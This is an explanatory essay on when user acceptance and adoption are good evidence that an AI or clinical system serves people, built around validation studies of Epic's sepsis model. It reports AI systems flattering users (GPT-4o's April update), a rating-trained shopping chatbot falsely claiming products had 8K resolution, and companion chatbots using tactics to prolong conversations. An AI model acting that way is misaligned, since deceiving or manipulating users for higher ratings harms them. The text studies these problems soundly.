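Visitors to Arena and users of Meta's chatbot rated answers they had received themselves. When a hospital installs a program that warns of dangerous illness, managers choose it, doctors and nurses use it, and patients bear the consequences. One such program, the Epic Sepsis Model, may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. One in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

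Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released the model in 2018. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model weights vital signs, laboratory results and other entries from a patient's record and combines them into a score. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set. Epic fitted the weights to about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 (Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues, *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, 2024).

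### How the model reached hospitals

Researchers had built many sepsis models, but few hospitals had adopted them. Makers of medical records software brought sepsis warnings into use by building them into programs that clinicians already had open, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software by 2021, and Epic did not charge them for the sepsis model.

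The news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for using its algorithms and making other upgrades, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and required hospitals to have a sepsis model, but not necessarily Epic's.

A hospital could therefore install the model because it was free and convenient and because adopting it was rewarded, regardless of how well it detected sepsis. A federal survey suggests that hospitals' use of predictive AI still depends heavily on their records software. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90 per cent of hospitals with the market-leading records vendor used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 50 per cent of those with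 other vendors. Part of that gap may reflect differences in hospitals' size and wealth.

### What the 2021 validation found

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with whether patients developed sepsis during 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

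The NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, gives the number of sepsis cases and how many the model missed. The AI Incident Database gives the number of alerts and how many were correct. The other entries in this table come from subtracting these numbers.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
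| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Of the 6,971 stays the model flagged, 843 (12 per cent) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent). Alerts were somewhat informative, since sepsis was about twice as common in flagged stays as in the others (12.1 against 5.4 per cent). But staff who assumed that patients without an alert did not have sepsis would have been wrong about one patient in 18.

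Unlike these counts, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the actual ones. If a model gave three patients risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent and somebody halved them all, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but the calibration would change. A hospital deciding who gets its three free intensive-care beds mainly needs good discrimination, whereas a doctor weighing an antibiotic's side effects against the danger of waiting needs to know the actual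 risk. The 2021 study found "poor discrimination and calibration", as quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected first to the threshold. It told Jercich that a score of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that a higher threshold would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. It would, but it would also have missed more than 67 per cent of cases, and no threshold could have raised the AUC of 0.63.

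Epic also pointed out that at this threshold the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. An alert could have been very valuable for those patients. They make up 7 per cent of the sepsis cases, or one patient for every 38 stays that the model flagged. Whether the alerts are worthwhile depends on how quickly staff can check each one and how many they can check before they stop paying attention.

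The dispute over definitions is harder to settle. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But he thought that billing codes were imprecise and that Epic had in effect built a model "to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians".

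A second Michigan study, of about 77,000 patients, showed how much the timing matters. According to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the researchers recalculated the AUC with fewer and fewer of the model's later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, throughout the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
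| Only those before anyone had ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. A model that uses those orders as inputs can score the right patients highly without giving doctors any new information. A hospital that checked only the first figure would have thought its warning system was excellent.

Epic's last point was that each hospital needs to tune the model before using it. Later studies of the original version support this. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the average AUC at 0.65, well below Epic's figures, but with very large differences between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. But if a model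 needs tuning at each site, the number of sites that have installed it is even weaker evidence that it works at any of them.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. The company began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

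Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally. The original version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's AUC was higher at every site. For the alert figures below, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases.

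| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Alerts that were right | Median warning before clinicians acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The warning times, which cover only the cases the model caught, suggest that the new version can give clinicians information they don't yet have, which the original mostly could not. A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of Michigan's cases.

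Most alerts are false, even at MetroHealth, because sepsis is rare. Out of 1,000 patients there, about 18 developed sepsis after the model had begun to score them, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the other 982, or about 39 people. That makes 50 alerts, about a fifth of them correct.

Local training did not fix calibration. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at a Massachusetts hospital group without showing staff the scores, so alerts could not influence which patients received the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis. The AUC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. But the scores, which run from 0 to 100, did not match patients' chances of having sepsis. At every threshold tested, no more than half of the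 patients who reached it had sepsis, so a nurse who read a score of 80 as an 80 per cent chance would have greatly overestimated the danger.

Results also depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. A patient who stays a week receives hundreds of scores, and staff have to deal with alerts as they arrive. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the new version at three Boston-area hospitals that had not trained it locally. Its AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals protect staff by silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one. Doing so cut the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed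 later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues found much better hour-by-hour performance at their four sites, so local training may make a large difference.

### Installed but not always used

According to Epic, 78 health care organisations were using the new version by May 2025 and 125 were still using the original. A combined adoption count would consist mostly of organisations using the weaker version. It also would not show whether anyone acted on the alerts.

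AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* reports that the original model produced more than 140,000 alerts at Yale's hospitals in the first ten months of 2023, and that staff acknowledged 13 per cent of them. AgileMD sells a competing product, so it had a reason to publicise the figure. An unacknowledged alert is also not necessarily wrong, because the patient may already have been receiving treatment. Still, Yale would have counted as a full adopter throughout, and Epic had earlier said the model cut sepsis deaths there by 7 per cent.

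Clinicians who dismiss alerts may be showing good judgement. The ten doctors and nurses whom Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed in Chicago said they dismissed alerts that contradicted their own assessment, or that came when they were already checking the patient for sepsis. Six of the ten viewed the original model positively, two were neutral and two negative. They liked its colour coding and being able to order tests directly from the alert. All five who saw alerts once a day or less were positive, but only one of the five who saw them more often was. With so few people, this difference could be chance, but it suggests an average satisfaction score might depend heavily on how many occasional users answered.

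Even frequent users can judge only part of the model's performance, because false alarms interrupt them but missed cases produce no alert. At Michigan, the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many, EHRIntelligence reported. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases only by going through the records.

The patients could have told the hospital even less. Alignment has to balance the interests of four parties, and patients belong to society rather than to the users. Many never learn that a program is scoring them. Someone whose treatment came three hours late cannot know that a better model would have triggered an alert.

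### Whether patients did better

A model with poor discrimination could still save lives if it prompted staff to act sooner, so patient outcomes are the most important evidence. In one before-and-after study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after staff began receiving alerts based on the original model. Dutta and colleagues warn that this result is prone to bias. The hospital identified sepsis from billing codes, and when staff look harder for sepsis they find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment doesn't improve.

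Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, reported in its *Sepsis Case Study* (2024) that sepsis mortality, adjusted for patients' risks, fell by nearly 20 per cent in a year, which it counted as 112 lives saved. But Ochsner wrote the report as an award entry, and it combined the model with remote nurses who supported the ward staff and may have accounted for most of the improvement.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial that gives firmer evidence and appears to have used Epic's original model. Among 598 emergency patients with sepsis, half had a warning flag in their record that also notified a pharmacist. Their median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours, against 3.0 for the others, and over the next four weeks they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. The trial took place at one hospital and can't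 separate the effect of the prediction from that of the pharmacist. But it is a reason not to dismiss the model on its AUC alone, because an imperfect warning can help when it reaches somebody whose job is to respond.

Neither of the large 2026 studies of the new version measured whether patients did better. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. METR had a similar problem when programmers would not give up AI.

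### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals report that local testing is now common. Chang and colleagues found that 82 per cent of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. The share that had evaluated all or most of them rose from 63 per cent in 2023 to 71 per cent in 2024. Fewer had checked all or most of their models for bias (57 per cent) or monitored them after installation (58 per cent). About half of the hospitals invited to take the survey responded, and 15 per cent of those using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had checked its accuracy.

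Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test the models. Paige Nong, who led an earlier study of hospitals' models, told the University of Minnesota that poorer hospitals buy these products "off the shelf", while richer ones can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house. Hospitals with less capacity to check whether a model suits their patients therefore rely more on the vendor's figures.

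*Alert to Action* describes how Ochsner tested Epic's model on its own patients for six months before its pilot, then limited interruptive alerts to people at high or very high risk. But hospitals do not always stop using a model after a bad result. Michigan's researchers published their AUC of 0.63 in 2021, yet the hospital was using the original version for alerts when it switched to the new one in late 2024. It may have had good reasons, since medical guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis and the simple checklists that hospitals could use instead have their own problems. Epic's director of nursing told Healthcare IT News that, in Epic's own analysis, the model flagged 27 per cent fewer patients than one common checklist (*Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

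## When acceptance is evidence of alignment and when it is not

Hospitals had reasons to install Epic's sepsis model that had nothing to do with how well it worked. Most of the other acceptance measures came from people who had used a system themselves and gained nothing by praising it, but their judgments were often wrong too.

| Case | Measure of acceptance | Independent measure | Direction of error | Who bore the cost |
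|---|---|---|---|---|
| What-if planning software | Users' ratings of its effectiveness | Quality of decisions in a simulation | Too favourable | Users, who spent longer |
| AI coding tools, early 2025 | Programmers' estimates of time saved | Hours recorded on randomly assigned tasks | Too favourable | The programmers |
| GPT-4o's April update | A/B test of ratings and use | Testers' impressions, then behaviour after release | Too favourable | Users whose doubts or anger it validated |
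| Flattering advice | Ratings, trust, intention to return | Willingness to make amends | Too favourable | The user and the other person in the quarrel |
| Claude conversations | Thumbs-up rate | Signs of false beliefs or regretted actions | Too favourable for false beliefs, not for regretted actions | Users and people they confronted |
| Companion chatbots | Engagement, attachment, time spent | Questionnaires on loneliness and health | Too favourable | Users, in time and perhaps in company |
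| Public votes on Arena | Choices between two answers | Share of factual claims that were true | No consistent direction | Users who relied on wrong answers |
| Epic's sepsis model | Number of hospitals using it | Sepsis cases in patients' records | Too favourable | Patients, and staff who checked false alarms |

Seven of the eight errors were at least partly in the product's favour. Researchers mostly test an acceptance measure when they already doubt it, so this proportion is not an estimate of how often acceptance misleads. People also made the opposite error. For example, MBA students saw no benefit in software that had improved their decisions.

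Sometimes user acceptance and measured quality seem to diverge only because the data mix different groups. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform with an AI model's grades of the sales conversations for qualities such as empathy. In a pilot with 14 conversations, better grades went with fewer sales. But the pilot mixed human salespeople, who made some sales, with an AI that made none, so the result mostly reflected the difference between the people and the AI. Among 60 conversations by human staff, better grades went with more sales (a correlation of 0.27). Even this doesn't show that the customers got good advice, because a sale is itself a form of acceptance.

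### Conditions for divergence

A harm lowers a rating or an adoption count only if somebody notices it in time, cares about it, and helps decide whether to keep the system. The user may be unable to observe the harm, as when a false belief feels just like a true one. The harm may come after the rating, or affect someone the user has no reason to think about. The person who adopts the system may also not be the one who uses it.

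Acceptance can also be high when the benefit is small. If acceptance is a target, a developer will look for anything that raises it, including things that don't help users. And if the candidates differ little in benefit, people will choose between them on other grounds, such as charm.

| Condition | Cases where it clearly held |
|---|---|
| The user cannot observe the outcome | Planning software, flattering advice, Claude conversations, Arena, sepsis model |
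| The cost comes later | GPT-4o update, Claude conversations, companion chatbots |
| The cost falls on others | Flattering advice, sepsis model |
| The adopter is not the user | Sepsis model |
| Acceptance is a target | GPT-4o update, Arena, sepsis model |
| The candidates differ little in real benefit | Planning software, companion chatbots, Arena |

The sepsis model met four of the six conditions, more than any other case. Acceptance was a target there because Epic rewarded hospitals for adopting such tools.

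METR's first coding trial fits none of them well. The programmers recorded their own hours, lost the time themselves and straight away, and could decline to use AI on any task. They had also worked both with and without it. They never saw how long a particular task would have taken by the other method, but that applies to almost every judgement of usefulness, including the accurate ones. A more specific explanation is that a difference of 19 per cent is hard to notice when one task takes twenty minutes and the next takes two hours. If so, the trial loosely fits the last condition, since the benefit or loss was small compared with everything else that varied.

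In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) groups the causes of misalignment under objectives, information and principals, meaning the people an AI system serves or affects. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. Even users who knew everything about a system's effects might give it the highest rating if it helped them while harming other people. LaCroix therefore argues that alignment is always relative to someone.

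### How a good measure can pick the worse version

The effect of small differences in benefit is easier to see in a simple model. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose each version of an assistant has some real benefit, b, and some appeal that brings no benefit, f, such as flattery. Users respond to both, so acceptance is

S = b + f

Suppose also that the appeal does as much harm as it gives pleasure, so the assistant's value to the user is

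V = b − f

If b and f vary independently from one version to another, the correlation between acceptance and value is

(var b − var f) / (var b + var f)

where var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation.

In a market of very different products, b might have a standard deviation of 2 and f a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is then (4 − 1) / (4 + 1), or +0.6, so popular products are usually better. If a developer instead compares several versions of a single product, their real benefits might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, while their appeal varies as much as before. The correlation becomes (0.25 − 1) / (0.25 + 1), or −0.6, so ratings favour the worse versions even though users judge in the same way.

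If b and f follow bell curves, the more popular of two products from the varied market is the better one about 70 per cent of the time. For two versions of the same product, that falls to about 30 per cent. A developer who releases the more popular of two similar versions loses about 0.4 points of value on average, compared with choosing at random. The loss rises to about 1.3 points with 27 versions, the number Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

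This result depends on how harmful the appeal is. If it is harmless, so that V = b, the correlation among similar versions drops to 0.45 but stays positive. With these standard deviations, higher acceptance starts to indicate a worse version once each point of appeal reduces the value to the user by more than a quarter of a point. The assumption of independence matters less, because the correlation keeps the same sign, though not the same size, if better versions also tend to be more appealing or less appealing.

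Under the model, both sides of the argument over public votes could be right. Arena's voters may be good at telling a strong AI model from a weak one, but their votes may still be a poor way to choose among one company's 27 draft models.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival, because it is quicker or cheaper to collect. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) says that a valid surrogate must correlate strongly with the outcome, and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture its full net effect on the outcome. Many surrogates fail the second requirement because a drug can also affect the patient in ways that bypass the surrogate.

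The best-known example is the treatment of irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who had them were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed hundreds of thousands of people a year drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so by the surrogate measure the treatment worked for all of them. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent) (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

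*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the term "surrogate paradox" for cases in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the actual outcome worse. A company that finds that satisfied users do better than dissatisfied ones could easily make the mistake of concluding that any change that raises satisfaction ratings will help users. Users may be satisfied because the assistant solved their problems, and making it more flattering can raise their ratings without solving any more of them.

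Surrogates can also work, and Ellenberg (1993) gives blood pressure as an example in *Surrogate endpoints*. Patients cannot feel the effect of lowering it, but large trials had shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood pressure drug needed only to lower the pressure. However, trials that rely on a surrogate as their main result overestimate the health benefits by more than 40 per cent, according to *Surrogate endpoints in trials*. DeMets and colleagues also warn that evidence validating a surrogate applies to a particular class of drugs and may not carry over even to another drug in the same class. By the same reasoning, evidence that ratings tracked the quality of one model is only weak support for trusting ratings of its successor, particularly if the developer trained the successor to earn high ratings.

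### Users with conflicting preferences

People using apps often want one thing in the moment and another on reflection, whereas a drug company and its patients can at least agree that the goal is staying alive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

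Their model describes someone looking through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and the model takes the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. It works as follows:

1. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p. If it does, the user continues without thinking.
2. If it doesn't, the considered self decides whether to stay.
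3. The considered self still wants more after each item with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
4. An item that the considered self wants is worth v on average. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done with the time.

The average session then contains 1/(1 − q) items that the user wants and p/(1 − p) that they don't:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

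net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to a made-up case in which v is 3 and W is 1.

| What the platform offers | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 10 |
| More of what the user wants (q = 0.889, p = 0) | 9 | 18 |
| Items that are harder to stop viewing (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 | 6 |
| The hardest to stop that the user will put up with (q = 0.8, p = 0.909) | 15 | 0 |

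If a platform tested either of the two middle versions against the starting point, it would see sessions grow from five items to nine. Session length would not show that one version nearly doubled the benefit and the other cut it by 40 per cent.

The considered self knows what a visit will be like and stays away if it would do more harm than good. So if p rises any further, session length drops from 15 to zero, and the platform's tests would show steady progress until its users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how hard its content is to stop viewing, the version with the longest sessions gives users no net benefit.

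Divergence can also occur without impulse, when content holds people longer because each item does less for them. For example, a series of instructional videos might cover what one short video could have explained. If v falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.9, the user views ten items instead of five and gets half the benefit, even with no impulsive self. A chatbot that spread one answer over ten messages would have the same effect.

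The platform in this model is trying to make its users happy, so removing the profit motive would not solve the problem. It goes wrong because it takes what users do as evidence of what they want. Session length is a reasonable guide in the model when none of the content is hard to stop viewing and all of it is about equally valuable. The version with the longest sessions is then close to the best one for users.

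The model assumes that users correctly predict how much time they will lose, so anyone who comes back expects to gain something. This assumption makes retention look better than the evidence on companion chatbots justifies. In the experiment on farewells, people stayed longest when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, but the hint didn't make them more inclined to quit, which suggests that people don't always see such tactics as a drawback.

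### Adoption that harms a community

Kleinberg and colleagues consider one user at a time. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when the users of two rival systems also affect one another. Two genies live at opposite ends of a village. Westly does whatever will make a villager feel that their wish came true, and represents an extreme form of training on human approval. Eastly first checks how much harm a wish would do in four categories (greed, ego, aggression and deceit), then grants it, changes it or refuses it. Villagers talk about their experiences and sometimes switch to the other genie.

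Part of the result supports trust in adoption, because it shows that the more careful system can win in a market. If villagers pay enough attention to one another's experience, there is a tipping point beyond which the whole village will probably adopt Eastly, the more careful system, even though it is less obliging.

But Eastly's success helps the village only if its check reflects what the villagers care about. In Lewis-Sandy's example, the villagers tell Eastly that they value honesty above all, so it watches for dishonest wishes and lets a greedy one through. The wisher is delighted, but the rest of the village is harmed later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Eastly's choices reduce the harm from deceit by 3 units and increase the harm from greed by 2. A check that counts only deceit would show an improvement of 3. If the villagers mind greed twice as much as deceit, they are worse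 off by 1, since 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, even though Eastly passes its own check and keeps its customers.

In the model the villagers can't undo this. Once everybody uses Eastly, nobody has a recent experience of anything else to compare it with.

The game is not based on data, and its harmful outcome requires special conditions. Eastly must be much more useful to the individual villager than Westly, by about four fifths of the maximum amount by which Westly can exaggerate its own benefits. Lewis-Sandy's basic set-up assumes instead that Eastly is never more useful than Westly to the person making the wish. If Eastly is less useful and its check is also wrong, villagers don't adopt it. The model shows that harmful adoption is possible without deception or stupidity, but it gives little reason to think such adoption is common.

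The hopeful part also assumes that villagers can look back and recognise that a wish did not really come true. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, so they had no disappointment to report to others.

### The case for trusting users

A defender of acceptance measures could say that these arguments imply that users are fools. People know their own goals, tastes and circumstances better than any developer does. Overriding their preferences is paternalistic, and the company doing it may have worse judgement than they do or interests of its own. People who reject a system also often turn out to be right.

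Several of the cases support this defence of users' judgement. Nurses at Michigan complained about the sepsis alerts a year before researchers published evidence that most of them were false. ChatGPT's users mocked the April update within days, though it had passed OpenAI's own tests. British civil servants were apparently right that Copilot helped them summarise reports. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, some people lost a model they had used well for creative work. The AI that graded Claude's answers for disempowerment was needlessly paternalistic when it faulted one for telling a hungry person with a deadline to have lunch.

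The defence is right about values, but many of the errors were about facts. People know best what they want from a tool, but not how many minutes it saved or whether a legal answer was correct. Telling someone about such an error doesn't override their preferences. A programmer who learns that AI slowed them down can still choose to keep it because the work feels easier, and that choice will be better informed.

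The charge of paternalism also doesn't apply when other people are harmed. Protecting a patient from a bad warning system doesn't restrict anybody for their own good, and neither does considering the interests of a partner who appears in a chatbot conversation only as the villain. These people did not choose the system, so we can't tell from its users' satisfaction whether it treats them well.

Developers who train a model on ratings still decide which reactions count and how much, so this isn't a neutral way of leaving the decision to users. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a kind answer on a bad day is approving of that answer, not asking for a model that praises everybody's ideas. They would probably be surprised to learn that they had helped to produce one.

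The objection is hardest to answer when a person's own wishes conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues judge the user by the user's own considered preferences rather than an outsider's, which removes much of the paternalism. But they assume that considered preferences are the ones that matter. Someone who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning and regrets it at breakfast may have been lonely that night, and the regret may come only from tiredness. A developer that responds by shortening everyone's conversations makes a choice that belongs to the user. It would at least need to know that users themselves wanted to stop sooner.

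Rejection deserves more weight than the absence of complaints, because people usually complain about something they have noticed. Rejection is most informative when people give a reason that somebody can check, such as that the chatbot pretended to have read a story. A low rating without such a reason is harder to interpret, since people have underrated decision software that helped them.

### When acceptance is good evidence

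A good rating is stronger evidence when a bad system would have been less likely to get one. Suppose a helpful system earns a good rating 90 per cent of the time, and a buyer initially thinks the system is equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful. If an unhelpful system would earn a good rating only 10 per cent of the time, the rating raises the odds that this one is helpful to nine to one. If an unhelpful system would also earn it 90 per cent of the time, the odds stay even. OpenAI's A/B test of its April update was close to the second case.

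Acceptance of dictation software is good evidence that it does what users want. People who speak a sentence and read the transcript see any mistake at once and have to correct it themselves. If they are free to type instead and still dictate every day, the software almost certainly works for them. Acceptance of a summary is less clear evidence. Someone who has read the original report can judge a summary of it well, but someone who asked for the summary to avoid reading the report can't tell what it left out.

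Acceptance is also stronger evidence when people give something up for it and claim a large benefit. For example, one programmer gave up pay by keeping tasks out of METR's study, saying they would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

When users can't judge for themselves, their ratings can still be useful if someone has compared them with real outcomes for the same kind of system and task. Doctors did this for blood pressure by comparing readings with patients' health outcomes.

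## Measures that track alignment more closely

### Ratings given after the outcome is known

A rating is more informative if people give it after seeing the results of the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference with a shopping chatbot in *RLHS*. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of each conversation, the usual method, and another on ratings given after the rater saw how the purchase turned out. During training, an AI model played the shoppers and simulated the outcomes.

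Someone who rates a chatbot's shopping advice before the product arrives has to guess how good the product will be, and the chatbot can raise that guess by exaggerating. This stops working once the rater knows the outcome. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the available ones had it. The version of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the version trained on ratings made with knowledge of the outcome told the customer that none did.

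Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again, and could return the product.

The researchers also scored how well each decision served the shopper. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option cost $1,200 scored 0.8.

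| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but a company that collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots equally good. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with benefit for the second chatbot but not for the first, so how a developer trains a chatbot can affect whether its ratings reflect benefit to users.

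This method suits shopping because a product's features can be checked, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A simulation of what happens after someone changes careers or leaves a partner would be mostly guesswork. Hindsight also covers only the choice a person made. People who didn't buy anything got no further information, so anyone the chatbot had wrongly discouraged from buying a good product had no reason to lower their rating.

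With real users, a developer can ask for a second rating some weeks later. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, propose a way to score the change. They are concerned with assistants that deliver a finished product before users have worked out what they need, as when a student who should be learning the material asks for a solved problem set. The student is pleased at first and may regret it later. Jo and colleagues call this false satisfaction and measure it as

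false satisfaction = max(s_T − s_(T+Δ), 0)

where s_T is the rating at the end of the conversation and s_(T+Δ) is the rating after a further period Δ. A student who gives 6 out of 7 on the day and 4 after failing a test scores 2. If the rating rises from 4 to 6, the score is 0.

The score is also 0 for someone who rates a wrong answer 6 both times because they still believe it. Waiting longer helps only if something exposes the mistake in the meantime. Because the formula counts falls but ignores rises, random variation inflates the average. If nobody's opinion has really changed but each second rating comes out one point higher or lower by chance, the average is still 0.5. Comparing two versions of a product is therefore safer than interpreting one average alone. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the follow-up data this measure needs are rarely available.

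### Tests with right and wrong advice

Reliance tests can reveal mistakes that users never discover. Researchers give people a mix of correct and incorrect advice, knowing which is which, and count how often people follow each kind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

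Many studies report only how far people move towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures of this. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they shift a numerical estimate towards the AI's. Someone who guesses 100, sees the AI's estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so both have the same weakness as a log of accepted answers. Suppose an AI gives ten right answers and ten wrong ones. Someone who follows all the right ones and four of the wrong ones has the same overall rate (70 per cent) as someone who follows seven of each.

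*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a reliance test on assistants that ask clarifying questions before they answer. 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions with fixed requirements. For half of the people, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. One of the three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, an answer might suggest a smart lock that the person could install themselves, as they wanted, but that took two weeks to arrive when they needed it within one.

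| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The acceptance rate for correct answers was 22 percentage points higher than for faulty ones without the questions, and 24 points higher with them. The questions made people accept more answers of both kinds, which a satisfaction survey would have recorded only as an improvement. They did not make people noticeably better at telling correct answers from faulty ones.

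Some of the extra acceptance was deserved, because the questions helped the assistant suit people's tastes. Requests for a different option on grounds of taste fell from 19 to 11 per cent of cases. Because people could also ask for changes on those grounds, Zheng and colleagues do not describe every unchanged answer as over-reliance.

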